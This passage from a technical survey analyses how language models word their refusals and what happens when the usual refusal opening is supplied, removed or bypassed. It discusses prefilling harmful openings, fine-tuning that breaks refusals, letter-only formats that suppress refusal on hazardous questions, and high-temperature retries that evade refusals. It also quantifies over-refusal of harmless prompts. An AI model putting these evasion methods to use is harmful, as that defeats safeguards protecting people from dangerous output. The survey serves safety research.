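The share of the most common group is easy to understand, but it leaves out how the remaining refusals are distributed. Entropy takes every group into account. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of the groups, the entropy in bits is

H = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

It is 0 if all refusals belong to one group and reaches its maximum of log₂ *m* if they are spread evenly over *m* groups.

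Suppose a model gives 100 refusals, of which 70 begin with "I", 20 with "Sorry", 5 with "As" and 5 with "It". These groups contribute 0.360, 0.464, 0.216 and 0.216 bits to the entropy, for a total of about 1.26 bits. An even split of 25 each would give 2 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of groups, which is about 2.4 for the uneven split and 4 for the even one.

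Stable rank comes from linear algebra and measures how far a single direction dominates a matrix. It is the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squares of all the entries, divided by the square of the largest singular value, which is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector of length 1:

stable rank of *M* = ‖*M*‖²_F / ‖*M*‖²₂

Applying this to first tokens requires a table with a row for each refusal and a column for each possible first token. Each row has a 1 in the column for that refusal's first token and 0 elsewhere. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) proves that the stable rank of this table is 1 divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common first token.

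With *N* refusals, the table contains *N* ones, so the sum of the squared entries is *N*. Each row has only one 1, so the columns are perpendicular and the squared singular values are the column totals. The largest is the count of the most common token, and dividing *N* by that count gives the stable rank. In the example, the stable rank is 100/70 = 1.43, and for the even split it is 100/25 = 4.

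For a given number of tokens, the stable rank is highest when the counts are as equal as possible. With 100 refusals and three tokens, at least 34 refusals must start with the same token, so the stable rank can't exceed 100/34 = 2.94.

The same calculation works for phrase families or five-word openings if each gets its own column. The next table compares the two measures for several ways of splitting 100 refusals.

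| Refusals in each group | Entropy (bits) | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 70, 30 | 0.88 | 1.43 |
| 70, 20, 5, 5 | 1.26 | 1.43 |
| 70, and 30 groups of one | 2.35 | 1.43 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 2.00 | 4 |

The three splits with a group of 70 have the same stable rank because only the largest group affects it. Entropy increases with every new rare opening, so the split with 30 one-off openings has higher entropy than the even split, even though one opening accounts for 70% of its refusals. Stable rank is the better guide to how far a model relies on one stem, while entropy is more informative about how many phrases a list would need to cover the refusals. Reporting the full counts lets readers calculate both.

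Most of the models discussed above have a very low stable rank at the first token. For Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of WMDP questions, it is 1/0.995, or about 1.005, though the phrase matching behind that figure tends to make refusals look more uniform. The stable rank also depends on how replies are grouped. In the counts by Chae and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B's most common five-word opening appears 249 times, while at least 1,119 replies begin with "I". Grouping by first token instead of five-word opening therefore divides the stable rank by at least about 4.5, regardless of the number of safe replies, which cancels out.

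Both measures describe a sample of replies, and the way researchers collect the sample can change them:

- **Sample size.** A small sample contains fewer of the rare openings, so its entropy is usually too low. To compare a model that refused 3,713 times with one that refused 375 times, researchers should repeatedly draw random sets of 375 refusals from the larger group and average the results.
- **Repeated prompts.** *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* pooled ten replies per question for Llama-3.1-8B. A question that the model refused every time counts ten times as much as one it refused once, so the openings it triggers carry more weight. Computing the shares for each question and then averaging them avoids this.
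- **Temperature.** In *The Alignment Tax*, the share of questions with only one group of answers fell from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 38% at 1.5. Li, Liu and colleagues made the smaller open models always choose the most likely token but left the commercial models on their default settings, so some of the differences they found may come from the settings.

### Three meanings of "low-rank"

A matrix has low rank if all its rows are combinations of a few directions. People who call refusals "low-rank" may mean that a model uses few wordings, that its refusals have few meanings, or that few directions in its activations control refusal. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true without the others.

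The claim about wordings has the most direct evidence, because anyone with a set of labelled refusals can count how often each wording appears. It is well supported for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, as long as the rule for grouping phrases is clear. There is much less evidence of this kind for models released in 2026.

To test the claim about meanings, a researcher could turn each refusal into a sentence embedding and find out how many dimensions the embeddings use. This involves subtracting the average embedding and computing the covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues measure how much the refusals vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their total gives shares *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, which one can summarise in two ways:

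effective rank = exp(−(*s*₁ ln *s*₁ + *s*₂ ln *s*₂ + …))

participation ratio = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …)

Effective rank applies the entropy formula to directions instead of phrases. For four directions with shares of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, the effective rank is 2.4 and the participation ratio is 1.9. Both would be 4 if the shares were equal.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) used both measures on models' answers to open-ended prompts. Averaged over 12 topics, five alternative ways of phrasing the prompt each increased the effective rank. The researchers warn that the increase could come entirely from more varied vocabulary and sentence structure. Embeddings capture some of the wording as well as the meaning, so a high effective rank does not prove that the answers express different ideas.

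A further problem is that many refusals mention the request. "I can't help you pick a lock" and "I can't help you write malware" differ only in topic. Embeddings of such refusals would spread over many dimensions even if the model had only one way of refusing. Comparing refusals of the same prompt, or removing the words that refer to the request, would reduce this effect.

No published study appears to have made this measurement for refusals, so the claim about meanings is the least well measured of the three. The closest substitute is the set of reasons that Li, Wang and colleagues labelled. These labels suggest that a model's refusals can mean much the same thing in many different words, as Claude Opus 4.6's do, but four categories are too few to show how much meaning varies within each one.

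Counting phrases cannot settle the claim about activations, which concerns the network's state before and during a refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct activation directions for 11 kinds of refusal. A network could also represent the decision to refuse along a single direction and still produce many wordings, if other parts of its activations determined the wording.

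## Testing what changes when the model is given a refusal stem

Researchers can test how a refusal stem affects the rest of a reply by supplying the stem themselves and seeing how the model continues. This is called refusal-stem priming, and it is needed because counting openings shows only how common a stem is. Researchers can prefill the start of the reply with the stem or put a refusal in an earlier turn of the conversation.

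### Setting up the comparison

The test should vary only the opening and keep the prompts, model version, sampling settings and judge the same. Each prompt goes to the model three times, once with no supplied opening, once with a refusal stem, and once with a neutral opening such as "Thank you for your message."

The neutral opening is necessary because any fixed text can change a reply. Such text might make a base model write more like an assistant or drift off topic, and either could change how often the answer is harmful. The results below are invented.

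| Supplied opening | Harmful answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 5% |
| Neutral | 50% | 6% |
| Refusal stem | 10% | 70% |

The refusal stem reduces harmful answers by 50 points compared with no opening. The neutral opening reduces them by 10, so the refusal wording accounts for the other 40. That wording also increases over-refusal by 64 points.

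Researchers need to test models on both harmful and safe requests because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. In *Refuse without Refusal*, two versions of Llama-3.1-8B each complied with 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, but one answered only 39% of XSTest's safe prompts and the other answered 71%. The version that answered 39% was trained on refusals that began with a refusal statement, while the other was trained on the explanations alone.

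Prefilling gives every prompt the same stem, which keeps the effect of the stem separate from differences between the requests. Comparing the replies that a model begins with "I cannot" on its own with its other replies would mix the two across many prompts, because a model says "I cannot" mostly in reply to the requests it is least likely to answer. That comparison would work for a single prompt, because the model continues "I cannot" in the same way whether or not it wrote the words itself.

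### Stems in models without safety training

Qi and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2024. They prefilled five refusal stems in the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, again using the 330 harmful instructions from their HEx-PHI benchmark, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the share of harmful replies from the base models, which had no safety training.

| Supplied opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
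|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the longest stem, both base models gave harmful replies no more often than Gemma's chat version did without any stem (2.1%).

This fits the view that a base model can already finish a refusal and mainly lacks the tendency to start one. It can finish the refusal without recognising that the request is harmful, because very few documents that answer a question with "I cannot" go on to provide the instructions.

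This would also explain why some stems work better than others. "I apologize" can continue in many ways, such as "for the late reply", after which an answer would be natural. Adding "but I cannot" rules out most of these, and the share of harmful replies falls from about 14% to 1–2%. Llama's chat version almost exclusively uses "I cannot" and "I apologize", the two stems that are least effective at preventing harmful replies in its base version.

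The experiment didn't include a neutral opening, so some of the drop could come from supplying any text at all, though this can't explain the large differences between stems. The judge checked only for harmful content, so rambling or irrelevant text would count as safe. Qi and colleagues also used only harmful instructions here, so the results don't show how many harmless requests the base models would have failed to answer after the same stems. The share would probably have been large, since the stem is the same whatever the request.

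The test is almost uninformative for the chat versions. Llama's gave no harmful replies even without a stem, so adding one could not improve its score. To find out how much a chat model relies on its usual opening, researchers have to replace that opening with something else. When Qi and colleagues prefilled the first tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies from the chat models rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. The models often failed to recover from a harmful opening, but this result does not isolate the effect of losing the refusal stem, because the supplied text also contained the beginning of an answer.

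### A forced refusal in a newer base model

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested a forced refusal on harmless prompts as well. They used it as a baseline for AlignBeam, their method for making models safer without retraining. They had the base model of Llama-3.1-8B begin its replies with "I cannot comply with that request because" and let it continue. Other studies often use the same short name for the chat version.

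A judge model rated 99.0% of the replies to AdvBench's 520 harmful requests as not harmful when the base model was forced to open with a refusal, compared with 52.5% when it was not. The 52.5% is so high because the base model often produced incoherent or repetitive text, which contains nothing harmful. String matching found a refusal phrase in only 17.5% of the replies without the forced opening. The forced opening was less effective on SORRY-Bench, where it raised the share rated not harmful from 34.9% to 74.5%, so about a quarter of the replies with the forced opening were still harmful.

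For the harmless prompts, Chawla and colleagues mainly use string matching to identify refusals. The next table shows how often this method classified a reply as a refusal.

| Prompt set | Prompts | No supplied opening | Forced refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful) | 520 | 17.5% | 97.7% |
| HarmBench, standard (harmful) | 167 | 15.0% | 82.0% |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful) | 440 | 10.9% | 63.0% |
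| OR-Bench-Toxic (disputed) | 585 | 12.3% | 59.5% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless part | 100 | 10.0% | 29.0% |
| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | 855 | 11.0% | 23.7% |

Chawla and colleagues treat OR-Bench-Toxic as a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, and count the rise from 12.3% to 59.5% as over-refusal. This is probably a mistake, because OR-Bench appears to include its toxic prompts to check that models still refuse when they should. The size of the increase also suggests that the prompts are harmful, since 47 points is close to the 52 points on SORRY-Bench and far larger than the 19 and 13 points on the two harmless sets. The increases on those harmless sets, from 10.0% to 29.0% on JailbreakBench's harmless prompts and from 11.0% to 23.7% on OR-Bench-Hard, are therefore better evidence of over-refusal.

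Even these figures are hard to interpret, because the forced opening contains "I cannot", which is on the researchers' list of refusal phrases. If they had scored whole replies, every rate in the last column would be 100%. They must have either scored only the text after the opening or not forced the opening every time. If they scored only the continuation, 29.0% is the share of harmless prompts for which the model added another listed phrase. The list includes "illegal" and "harmful", which could easily follow "because". Every reply would still have begun by declining, so the true rate of over-refusal could be much higher. Measuring how often the model went on to help anyway would require a judge that reads the whole reply.

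If that reading is right, the results also show that the request still affects the reply after the opening. The same forced opening led to a further refusal phrase in 97.7% of replies to AdvBench but only 29.0% of replies to the harmless JailbreakBench prompts. Without it, the rates were 17.5% and 10.0%. The base model can apparently distinguish many harmful requests from harmless ones, but it rarely refuses the harmful ones unless its reply already begins with a refusal.

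The study's baselines don't include a neutral opening. One baseline is a written instruction to be safe, which didn't increase refusals on AdvBench (they went from 17.5% to 15.6%). Words at the start of the reply were far more effective than an instruction in the prompt, at least for a base model that has never learned to follow instructions.

AlignBeam blends the base model's next-token probabilities with those of a small safety-trained chat model for only the first few tokens, and a judge model then picks the safest of several drafts. The opening can therefore vary with the request. When Chawla and colleagues blended three tokens, string matching counted 92.7% of the AdvBench replies as refusals. Blending 20 tokens raised this only to 97.3%. So a few blended tokens are enough to turn most replies into refusals, even when nobody chooses their exact wording.

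The researchers present lower over-refusal as AlignBeam's main advantage over a forced opening, but the published difference is small. AlignBeam refused 26.0% of the 100 harmless JailbreakBench prompts, compared with 29.0% for the forced opening. On OR-Bench-Hard, the rates were 22.3% and 23.7%. If the scoring of the forced-opening responses left out their first words, the real advantage could be considerably larger.

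### Refusals earlier in the conversation

A refusal can also affect later replies in the same conversation. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) used a language model to try to draw unsafe replies from six chat models in five-turn conversations across seven languages. An attack counted as successful if a judge model rated any of the five replies unsafe. On average, 54.7% of attacks succeeded, but only 6.64% did when the first reply was a refusal. The researchers conclude that an initial refusal makes a successful attack harder because it stays in the context that the model conditions on.

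Part of this gap comes from how the rates are measured. In 30.5% of all conversations, the first reply was already unsafe. Singhania and colleagues define a refusal as a reply that gives no information about the request, so a refused first reply can hardly be unsafe. Conversations with an unsafe first reply therefore count toward the 54.7% but, almost by definition, not toward the 6.64%.

The published averages allow a rough correction. Suppose that no refused first reply was unsafe.

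- The first reply was a refusal in 29% of conversations, and 6.64% of these later succeeded. That is 1.9% of all conversations.
- The first reply was unsafe in 30.5%, which leaves 40.5% in which it was neither unsafe nor a refusal.
- Successes in this remaining group make up 54.7 − 30.5 − 1.9 = 22.3% of all conversations, and 22.3 / 40.5 is about 55%.

Among conversations with no unsafe reply in the first turn, later attacks succeeded in about 55% of those where the model had not refused and about 7% of those where it had, so the correction hardly changes the gap.

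Selection is a more serious problem, because the prompts that a model refuses first may be the harder ones for an attacker. Suppose that, whatever the first reply is, attacks succeed 7% of the time on the subjects of 30% of conversations and 75% of the time on the subjects of the other 70%. If the model happens to refuse first in exactly the 30%, the overall success rate is 0.30 × 7% + 0.70 × 75% = 54.6%, and the rate after a refusal is 7%. These rates almost exactly match the published figures, even though the refusal has no effect in this example.

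The prompts in the study differed in difficulty. Of the first replies to direct questions from a public benchmark, 49.2% were refusals, and attacks starting from those questions succeeded in 45.4% of conversations. For prompts by experienced human testers, the figures were 11.6% and 60.8%. Two sets of machine-written prompts had nearly the same rate of first refusals, about 27–28%, but attacks succeeded in 50.8% of conversations with one set and 61.9% with the other. Something about the prompts other than the rate of first refusals must account for that difference.

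Differences between the six models may also contribute, since a cautious model both refuses more often at first and resists more later. But they can't fully explain the gap, because it also appears within single models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate was 40.6% overall and 8.2% after a refusal.

### The same request with and without an earlier refusal

To remove selection effects, researchers have to send the same final request both with and without an earlier refusal. Jordan did this with nine models and 60 requests, each repeated ten times per condition. Every final request asked for a negative opinion about a type of real institution. In the first condition, the final request was the only message. In the second, the model had already answered a harmless factual question on the same topic. In the third, the model had already received an exaggerated version of the request, designed to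 make it refuse. The table shows how often each model complied with the final request.

| Model | Request alone | After an answered question | After the exaggerated request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
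| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

An earlier refusal made four Claude models comply more often than the request alone did. It made Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro comply less often. The changes in GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were small enough to be due to chance.

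The results look different when the answered question is used as the control. All nine models complied less often after a harmless exchange than with no earlier exchange. None complied less often after a refusal than after the harmless exchange, although the difference was only one or two points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. The apparent effect of the refusal in these two models could therefore come from having any earlier exchange.

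Jordan prefers the request alone as the baseline, which makes sense for testing whether the persuasion technique works better than simply asking. The answered question is a better control for testing whether a refusal in the context makes further refusals more likely, since both conditions then contain an earlier turn. It is still imperfect because the exaggerated request also makes the final one look modest. This contrast seems to matter, since all nine models complied less often when the earlier refusal concerned an unrelated topic.

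These were requests for opinions, and Jordan selected ones that Opus 5 sometimes refused, so the results may not carry over to dangerous requests. A separate test used prompts from public benchmarks that the models had sometimes refused. No model complied significantly more often after a refusal, and Opus 5 complied 13.3 points less often. Jordan also cites a 2023 experiment by Wei and colleagues in which adding made-up examples of refusals to the context made attacks succeed less often.

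An earlier refusal therefore probably protects against some harmful requests, but the drop from 54.7% to 6.64% doesn't measure how much. An experimenter could measure the protection by starting each conversation with the same harmful prompt, supplying either a refusal or a harmless reply of similar length, and then continuing with identical messages.

### Starting a refusal and finishing it

A model can begin with "I cannot" and still go on to help. The overall share of harmful replies therefore depends on both steps:

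harmful share = (share that start with a refusal × share of these that turn harmful) + (share that start otherwise × share of these that are harmful)

Two hypothetical models could both answer 5% of harmful requests. The first starts a refusal 95% of the time and always completes it, but gives a harmful answer whenever it starts in any other way. The second always starts a refusal, but abandons it 5% of the time. The first would become unsafe if something prevented it from starting with a refusal. These numbers don't show what the second would do without the stem, because it always starts with one.

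In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) separately studied how a chat model recognises that a request is harmful, starts a refusal and completes it. They tested whether two versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat that complied with harmful requests after further training could still complete a refusal started for them.

The original chat model supplied the openings. The researchers sampled five of its refusals for each harmful instruction, cut them off at various lengths and prefilled them in the altered models. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, then checked the continuations. Because the altered models might differ in how often they gave unsafe replies in the first place, Leong and colleagues report a ratio:

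normalised unsafe rate = unsafe replies with the refusal opening / unsafe replies without it

If a model gave 80 unsafe replies without the opening and 40 with it, the ratio would be 0.5. A ratio of 0 would mean the opening prevented every unsafe reply, and 1 would mean it made no difference.

With refusal openings of up to 50 tokens, the models still gave unsafe replies about half as often as they did with no refusal (a ratio of around 0.5), even though 50 tokens are enough for a complete refusal and much of an explanation. One of the two altered models was worse than the other at completing refusals, and adding a system prompt that asked for safe behaviour helped only a little.

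The base version of Llama-2-7B did much better in the test by Qi and colleagues. Their figures give a ratio of 0.24 after "I cannot" (16.4 / 68.6) and 0.03 after "I apologize, but I cannot". The prompts and judges differed, so the exact values are not comparable. Still, a model without safety training could complete a refusal from a few words, while altered versions of a safety-trained model often failed to do so from 50 tokens. The ability to complete a refusal may come from pretraining, as Qi and colleagues suggest, but later training can evidently weaken it.

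Chawla and colleagues also saw models abandon refusals. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, a maths chat model, began to refuse when AlignBeam steered its first six tokens, but then gave the harmful answer. The researchers had to steer 20 tokens to suppress this. Some models did the same without any steering, particularly with requests about fraud or privacy. On JailbreakBench's 100 harmful prompts, string matching counted 30 of the unmodified base Llama-3.1-8B's replies as refusals, but a judge model rated only 11 as safe. At least 19 replies therefore contained both a listed refusal phrase and unsafe content. Not all of these began as refusals, because words such as "illegal" can also appear in a compliant answer.

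Researchers disagree about how well base models complete refusals. Qi and colleagues expect models to learn this in pretraining, but Chawla and colleagues write that base models have no training signal for what follows a refusal, and that long continuations contain made-up material. Both could be partly right, because a base model may finish the sentence that declines the request and then drift, since many kinds of text can follow a refusal in a document. A judge that checks only for harmful content would usually rate such a reply as safe.

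When a reply opens with a standard refusal phrase, AlignBeam stops it no more than 20 tokens after the steered part, to avoid the drift. This cutoff is sensible in a product, but in an experiment it could hide cases where a model refuses in its first sentence and complies in its second.

Attacks can suppress the refusal stem or break the link between the stem and the refusal that usually follows. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that suppressing refusal stems raises attack success. It lowered the AdvBench safety score of Llama-3.1-8B's chat version from 94.42 to 86.54 (out of 100, where higher is safer). They also found that fine-tuning can break the link, which lowered the same score to 33.65, compared with 88.46 after ordinary fine-tuning. The altered model can still open with words such as "I can't help" before it complies.

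## Checking formats that leave no room for the refusal stem

An ordinary request can also rule out the refusal stem. A model asked to answer with a single letter can't follow that instruction and begin with "I cannot". If refusal depended entirely on its first words, such requests should make refusals less common, even without hostile wording. The evidence is mixed. Asking for a one-letter answer nearly eliminates refusals, but when random sampling makes a model start without its usual stem, it often still refuses in other words.

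### Multiple-choice questions

Each of WMDP's 3,668 questions has four options, and evaluators usually score the letter the model picks. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compared this format with open questions in the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. To make the open questions, the researchers removed the options and reworded 830 questions that referred to them, so that "Which of the following genes" became "What genes". They sampled ten open answers per question from Llama and eight from Qwen. In the letter format, they counted a refusal whenever the most likely first token was not A, B, C or D.

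Both models almost never refused in the letter format, even on questions they usually refused when no options were given. They picked the correct letter about as often on those questions as on questions they never refused, so the refusals without options were not due to a lack of knowledge.

The instruction to give only a letter is mainly responsible for the difference, and the options alone do little. The researchers tested the two separately on 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly in letter form. When the prompt contained only the question and its options, the probability that the reply would begin with "I" was about 0.5. It stayed between 0.34 and 0.52 when they added a sentence describing the task as multiple choice. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter reduced it to about 0.05, whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the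 user's message. Qwen behaved similarly, though the test included only 40 of its refused questions.

The researchers tracked this layer by layer with a tuned lens, which estimates the model's next token from the activation at each layer. In the letter format, Llama's probability for the correct letter rises steeply between layers 15 and 18, while the probability of "I" stays near zero at every layer. In the open format, the probability of "I" rises gradually from layer 11 to layer 25, and rises more for questions the model usually refuses. Qwen follows the same pattern in later layers (22–25 for the letter and 16–35 for the refusal token).

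The researchers conclude that a fast route to a letter suppresses the slower build-up of a refusal, but the timing only partly fits this. In the open format, the refusal token starts to rise at layer 11, several layers before the letter becomes likely. If the two competed, there should be some sign of refusal at those layers in the letter format, but none is visible. The instruction may instead keep the refusal from starting at all. The readings can't settle which explanation is right, because the early rise is small and the researchers trained a separate lens for each format.

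They also measured how closely Llama's activations aligned with a refusal direction, computed from prompts the model had refused and prompts it had answered. Their measure, cosine similarity, is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. At layer 11, questions that Llama usually refused scored 0.11–0.12 in open form and less than 0.04 in letter form. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03 and plainly harmful ones about 0.34. Even the open WMDP questions thus scored closer to harmless prompts than to plainly harmful ones, so the letter format might have less effect on blatant requests. The difference between formats was much smaller in Qwen.

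The most direct test was to switch off attention heads, the units that make up the attention in each layer. Switching off the ten heads in Llama that contributed most to the answer letters lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised that of "I" from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. This is causal evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the effect is small compared with the 0.5 probability of "I" without the letter instruction, and it did not appear in Qwen.

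A high WMDP score therefore shows that a model has hazardous knowledge, but not whether it would refuse to share it. Two models with the same score could refuse open questions at very different rates. The researchers recommend reporting letter scores alongside open-ended tests. Picking one of four letters also reveals much less than a written answer, so a model that answers these questions isn't necessarily unsafe. Both models in the study are small, but the researchers cite a separate test of 14 models in which forced choices among harmful options also led to more policy violations.

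### Reasoning traces that open with "Okay"

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, so its first words are rarely a refusal stem. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied smaller models that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. When they gave harmful prompts to the 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions, the vast majority of responses began with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model later refused. The first token predicts refusal well in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, but hardly at all in these models.

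Yang and colleagues link many unsafe answers to this opening. They tracked a refusal signal through each response by comparing the model's activations with directions taken from a related chat model. While the chat model and the reasoning model processed a harmful prompt, the signal was partly similar in both. At the first token of the response, it stayed strong in the chat model but dropped sharply in the reasoning model. Some of this gap is expected, because the chat model has typically just written "I" and the reasoning model "Okay", and different words produce different activations. The signal also dropped in the 8-billion-parameter model when the prompt was harmless.

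Changing the opening provides better evidence. Yang and colleagues supplied the first words of the trace and measured the attack success rate on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests.

| Opening of the trace | 7-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 49.2% | 37.4% |
| "Safety" | 20.1% | 4.5% |
| Seven longer safety openings | 15.7–27.8% | 3.5–10.5% |

A single word produced most of the improvement. But the comparison didn't include a neutral opening, so it is unclear whether mentioning safety helped or whether any word other than "Okay" would have worked as well. The openings also made the models more cautious with harmless requests. With the longest opening, over-refusal on XSTest rose from 13.2% to 38.0% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 5.2% to 22.4% in the 8-billion-parameter model. Some reasoning models have much less need for a supplied opening.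 Without one, Qwen3-8B had an attack success rate of only 5.8% on the same requests.

Starting a reply with "Okay" doesn't always lead to compliance. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) tested several openings on the base model of Olmo 3 7B. The researchers sampled eight replies to each XSTest prompt and used the guard model WildGuard to label refusals and harmful content separately.

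| Supplied opening | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Harmful replies to unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 27.3% | 5.5% |
| "Okay" after a space | 38.2% | 42.5% | 9.2% |
| "Okay" after a full stop and a paragraph break | 81.9% | 0.2% | 4.2% |

The punctuation and spacing before the word more than doubled the refusal rate and almost eliminated harmful replies. This is probably because Olmo's training data contains many machine-written reasoning traces, most of which open with "Okay". After a paragraph break, the base model tended to write a similar trace, first describing the user's request and then declining if it was harmful. After a space, it often answered immediately. Its replies were about 600 tokens long after a paragraph break and 140 after a space.

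Supplying an apology as the opening was less selective. WildGuard labeled all but 7 of about 1,600 replies to unsafe prompts as refusals, but the model also declined to explain how to stop a Python process in 7 of 8 replies. WildGuard's input included the supplied apology, which may have inflated these refusal rates.

The benefit of the paragraph break has not carried over to other models. In the base versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, "Okay" after a paragraph break reduced refusals of unsafe prompts. Even for Olmo, the low over-refusal rate is slightly uncertain, because 19% of replies to safe prompts after this opening reached the length limit and could have ended in a refusal. Still, the Olmo result shows that a model can lose its refusal stem and refuse harmful requests more often if the new opening leads into text that examines the request.

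### Random sampling at high temperature

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so a model whose most likely opening is a refusal stem will always produce that stem. Random sampling can miss it, more often at a higher temperature. If a token has probability *p* at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*. At a temperature of 2, it is proportional to the square root of *p*.

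Suppose a refusal stem has a probability of 0.98 and the only alternative has 0.02. At a temperature of 2, their weights are √0.98 = 0.990 and √0.02 = 0.141, so the alternative's probability becomes 0.141 / 1.131, or 12.5%. The chance that at least one of ten replies omits the stem rises from 18% to 74%. A real vocabulary has many thousands of unlikely tokens that all gain probability at this temperature. The text would often turn into nonsense if the software did not exclude the least likely tokens before each draw.

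*Refusal-Gated Decoding* measured the effect in seven open-weight models with 2,650 prompts from JailbreakBench, XSTest and WildJailbreak. For each model, the researchers took the prompts it refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten new replies to each prompt. Three judge models voted on whether each reply was a refusal. At a temperature of 2, an average of 91.9% of the replies were still coherent refusals, with a range of 84.0% to 97.9% across models and benchmarks.

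Most of the loss occurs at very high temperatures. Llama-3.1-8B kept over 98% of its refusals at a temperature of 1, over 97% at 1.5 and about 92% at 2. The last two figures depend on a sampling method that excludes unlikely tokens differently from the model's default method. The researchers used it because nearly all of the model's text at a temperature of 2 was garbled with the default.

A user who can retry has a better chance of avoiding a refusal than these averages suggest. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts got at least one coherent reply that wasn't a refusal in ten attempts. If refusals failed equally often on every prompt, the average failure rate of 8.1% per reply would affect about 57% of prompts in ten attempts. The failures are therefore probably concentrated on certain prompts, although garbled replies account for part of the 8.1%. A reply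 that doesn't refuse isn't necessarily harmful, especially since some of the prompts were harmless.

Qwen2.5-7B can refuse without using its usual stem. Under greedy decoding, 87 of its 91 refusals of harmful JailbreakBench prompts began "I'm sorry, but I". At a temperature of 2, 43% of replies to refused prompts departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of these, or roughly a fifth of all replies, no longer matched any refusal phrase on the researchers' list. But only 6.6% of replies to refused JailbreakBench prompts were no longer coherent refusals. If the two measurements are comparable, at least two thirds of the replies that matched no listed phrase were still refusals, worded differently. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the stem alone produces the refusal.

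The researchers' remedy, refusal-gated decoding, relies on the stems being predictable. The software writes a greedy draft and compares it with a list of refusal phrases after each token. A draft that begins with "I" could still become "I cannot", so the software continues. If the draft begins with "To", it can't match any of the phrases, so the software discards it and samples a reply as usual. The user receives the greedy draft only if the completed draft still matches a refusal phrase.

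With this method, the average share of refusals that remained refusals at a temperature of 2 rose from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of refused prompts that got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten replies fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%. At least 98.1% of the prompts that a model did not refuse under greedy decoding still got a randomly sampled reply as usual, and their typical delay grew by only 2–4%.

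The method works less well when refusals are worded unusually. It missed 20.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy refusals, compared with 2.5% of Llama's. Across all models, most of the missed refusals opened by deflecting the question, objecting to it or declining in words not on the list. Only about a fifth of Qwen's missed refusals turned into non-refusals when the software sampled a new reply. The method also preserves mistaken refusals of harmless prompts, and it does not protect against harmful requests that the model answers under greedy decoding.

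### Diffusion language models

Most language models choose the first words of a reply first. A diffusion language model instead starts with a reply made up entirely of blanks, predicts a token for every blank at once and keeps some of these predictions. It repeats this over many steps until no blanks remain, so it may fill in the last word of the reply before the first.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, studied refusals in two diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. About 97% of the LLaDA chat model's safe replies to StrongREJECT followed the pattern "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." In both chat models, "sorry" and "can't" were most often the leading candidates for a position within the first 8% of steps and the first 2–8% of positions. Refusal words therefore tend to appear early in generation and near the start of the reply, although the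 architecture requires neither.

To find out which matters more, the researchers placed "I'm sorry, I can't help you." at different points in a blank 128-token reply. The phrase was present from the first step in every case, so only its position varied. The table gives the base models' attack success rates on StrongREJECT.

| Position of the refusal | LLaDA-8B base | Dream-7B base |
|---|---|---|
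| No refusal supplied | 86.3% | 66.5% |
| At the start | 7.7% | 10.9% |
| One eighth of the way in | 16.6% | 24.6% |
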